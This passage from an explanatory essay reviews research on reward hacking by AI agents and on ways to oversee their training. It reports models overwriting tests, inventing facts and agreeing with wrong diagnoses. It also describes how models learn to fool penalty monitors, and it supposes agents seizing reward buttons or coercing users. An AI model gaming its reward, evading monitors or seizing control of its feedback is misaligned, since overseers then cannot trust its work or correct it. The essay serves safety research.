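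The new part replaces the perfect overseer with a learned one. Two models estimate how likely an action is to belong to proper behaviour and to cheating, and the difference between the estimates serves as the approval. The best agent trained this way never cheated either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original. An agent that mostly fails has had little opportunity to learn to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned overseers are safe.

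### Learning from the world instead of from a judge

Silver and Sutton (2025) recommend nearly the opposite approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that training on human judgment limits how good an agent can become, because the agent cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They want agents to learn over months or years from "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of actions. A health assistant's reward might combine resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's might be the pupil's exam results. A person's report can also count if it describes a consequence, such as a rating of a cake from someone who has eaten it rather than from an expert who has only read the recipe.

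"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that a neural network select and combine reward signals according to the user's goal, and that the user's satisfaction adjust this network over time. The agent would not maximise one fixed signal forever, because signs of human concern would lead to a correction if it started to pursue a signal too far. The paper compares this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other when somebody games the system, and concedes that the method does not guarantee perfect alignment.

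The best example of learning from experience in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaProof is strong evidence that grounded rewards work when the agent cannot influence their source. It is much weaker evidence for the other signals the paper lists, which include profits, likes and visits. Some signals are easy to falsify. For example, anyone can raise a step count by shaking the step counter. The global carbon dioxide level, which the paper suggests for a climate agent, is much harder to falsify, but one agent's effect on it would usually be too small to measure.

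Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that an agent could maximise such rewards by means nobody wants, even if every measurement is accurate. For example, a fitness agent could force its user to exercise constantly by threatening to kill them. The user would have an excellent heart rate and step count but be miserable. An agent able to do this could presumably also stop the user from changing the reward, or coerce a favourable report.

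Byrnes expects ordinary corrections to work in the near term. People could control a button that rewards the agent, and press it only once they were sure they would not regret it. This would deal with plans that sound plausible but fail, if the agent could learn from such rare rewards. It would work until the agent could seize the button. Byrnes guesses that a safe reward function for such an agent exists, but says that nobody has found one.

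One reply is that reward hacking would also limit the agents' abilities. Training that rewards papers that look good but contain errors will not produce a great scientist, so companies will have to solve the problem to make progress. Byrnes answers that a company can wait to give the reward until it knows the paper is right. That would make the agent more capable, but it would not make the agent safe once the agent could control the reward.

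The dispute therefore depends largely on whether people will still be able to correct the reward when they discover it is wrong. Silver and Sutton themselves expect that people will have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act alone for long periods. They also point out that real experiments take time, which may slow the agents' progress and leave more time for corrections. But slow feedback also delays the discovery of a bad reward.

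### How well AI judges do on long tasks

Human panels cannot approve every step of a large training run. Suppose an agent's six-month project has 26 weekly plans, and three scientists each spend an hour reviewing every plan. Reviewing one project takes 78 hours, and reviewing a thousand takes 78,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work for one person. Developers will have to leave most of these judgments to AI.

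*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) measures how well AI systems judge long computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or designing a logo across several programs. The researchers collected 166 hours of recordings of people at work. Each person wrote two similar instructions and recorded one session for each. The researchers created failures by pairing a recording with the other instruction. In one example, the instruction asks for a triangle, but the person in the recording draws, colours and exports a pentagon. The work looks successful unless the judge notices that the shape is wrong.

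The benchmark has 1,373 such items, with a median of 121 steps. The best AI judge that could search through the recordings, GPT-5.5, scored 80.9% on the harder items, where guessing would score 50%, and 92.6% on the easier ones. Search access helped some models and hurt others. Newer models may do better.

The kinds of errors a judge makes matter as much as its overall score. On the harder items, GPT-5.5 accepted 72% of successes and 10% of failures. With these error rates, if an agent succeeds half the time, 88% of the work the judge approves is successful. If the agent succeeds only a tenth of the time, that figure drops to 44%, so most of the rewards go to failures. A judge that is good enough for an agent's routine tasks may therefore be unreliable on the hardest ones, where the agent has the most to learn from training.

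The judges made these errors even though the people in the recordings were working honestly and had no reason to hide a mistake or explain it away. An agent in training may learn to do both, and the overseers in experiments by Smith and colleagues often accepted false claims from other models. The scores are therefore probably closer to an upper limit on how well these judges would do in training.

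Using the same judge for training and evaluation could also hide the judge's faults. Chen and colleagues warn that the training signals for long-running agents and the tests that evaluate them may share assumptions about what counts as progress. If one model approves an agent's steps during training and also grades the finished agent, a habit of the agent's that misleads the model will look like progress both times.

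### Penalising what a monitor detects

Developers can add a second AI system, a monitor, that looks for cheating and lowers the reward when it finds some. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests how well this works on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model learned to cheat without being prompted to. It overwrote the tests for its code, agreed with patients' wrong diagnoses, and invented facts for biographies.

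In the coding task, simple penalties usually failed. When the monitors were language models that read the answers, the cheating model learned to add reassuring explanations or a printed message that all tests had passed. When they examined its internal activity, the model first exploited their existing blind spots and later changed that activity so that they no longer recognised the cheating. Monitors that had been very accurate before training became much less accurate during training.

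The researchers then made artificial monitors that had access to the right answer but sometimes gave the wrong one at random. Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time worked as well as or better than real monitors with the same or higher initial accuracy. The model could not learn to predict the random errors, so it could not exploit them. This suggests that developers should choose a monitor partly by how well it withstands an agent trying to get past it, not only by its score on a fixed test.

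Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed cheating better but also taught the model more ways to evade the monitor. Including easier problems helped, presumably because honest work then earned a reward more often. Wong and colleagues used these findings to design better monitors for the medical and biography tasks, and in some cases cheating fell to its level before training. This suggests that a penalty can work, but the evidence comes from one small model on short tasks. A long-running agent would have many more opportunities to discover a monitor's weaknesses.

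### Which institutional safeguards carry over?

Auditing and prediction markets have rules that keep a judge independent of the person being judged. The table lists four that could apply to training AI agents. Most of the evidence for these rules concerns people.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the judge after the work ends | Untested; random assignment beforehand is tested only on people | Needs a pool of qualified judges, who cannot guide the work |
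| Fix the criteria and store the records early | Secure feedback is tested on AI in a simulation; fixed criteria for long projects are untested | The criteria cannot reflect what people learn later |
| Have a judge whom the agent never meets make spot checks | Tested on people as part of a larger reform; a detector kept out of training is tested on AI in a simulation | Each check repeats expensive work |
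| Pay the judge an amount that does not depend on the verdict | Tested only on people, as part of the same reform | Somebody else must pay, and a flat fee gives no reason to be careful |

**Drawing the judge at random after submission** stops an agent from tailoring its work to one person. Suppose a certain style of report raises the chance of approval by 30 percentage points with one judge out of ten, but writing it takes time from the project and lowers the chance by 5 points with every judge. Using the style then raises the agent's chance of approval by 25 points if it knows that this judge will review the report, but lowers it by 2 points on average if the judge is drawn from all ten after the agent submits (0.1 × 30 − 5).

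Choosing a judge by lottery doesn't protect against a style that works on all ten judges. Over thousands of training projects, an agent can learn what the pool as a whole tends to reward. Ten copies of one AI model would be a poor pool, because they share most of their weaknesses. Judges who differ should work better, for the same reason that random errors made the artificial monitors hard to exploit. The lottery also makes the reward noisier, because it depends partly on whether the agent drew a strict judge. Using several judges per project would reduce the noise but cost more.

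**Fixing the criteria and records early** includes keeping feedback where the agent can't alter it. The REALab experiment supports this measure: tampering occurred in 6% of rounds instead of 78%, and the agent did the task far better. It also includes protecting the logs of a real project, which is harder because the agent needs access to its own data. The agent could be allowed to add entries but not to change or delete them. It could still enter false data, so the instruments should send their readings directly to the archive.

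Nobody appears to have tested whether criteria fixed at the start make a long-running agent more honest. If a six-month project revealed that the original question was wrong, such criteria would still reward the agent for answering it. People who have no contact with the agent could approve dated amendments that apply only to later work. This would keep some flexibility, but the agent could still influence the approvers through the results it chooses to report.

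**Spot checks** were one part of the reform in Gujarat that reduced false audit reports by about 80%, but nobody knows how much they contributed. For a check to deter an AI agent, it has to change the reward. Suppose a faulty project that slips past the first judge earns 1, and a second judge checks 20% of projects and always finds the fault. Cheating has an expected reward below zero only if the penalty F satisfies

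0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × F < 0,

which means F must be greater than 4. But Wong's results suggest that heavy penalties also teach evasion. Once a check affects the reward, the agent in effect meets the judge through training, even if the two never exchange a word.

Developers could keep some checks out of training and use them only to decide whether to release the agent. The REALab detector caught all the tampering by an agent that had never trained against it. Developers would need enough checks to catch rare faults. They would also have to avoid repeatedly retraining the agent until it passes, because that would select for agents that can get past these checks too.

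**Pay that does not depend on the verdict** protects the independence of a human judge who might otherwise favor a developer in the hope of more work. An AI judge isn't paid, but its developers can create similar pressure through how they train or select it. A company that picks the judge model that gives its agents the best scores is selecting for leniency. Training the judge and the agent on the same reward gives both an incentive to favor high scores. In the closest test on AI, Llama graded its own summaries and overrated them more when the grades determined its reward.

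In Gujarat, the reform paid auditors a flat fee at first and then a bonus for agreeing with the backchecks. Developers could similarly reward an AI judge for matching later, more thorough reviews. This would reward accuracy only if those reviews are independent of the agent. If the report that misled the judge also misleads the reviewers, the reward reinforces the judge's mistake.
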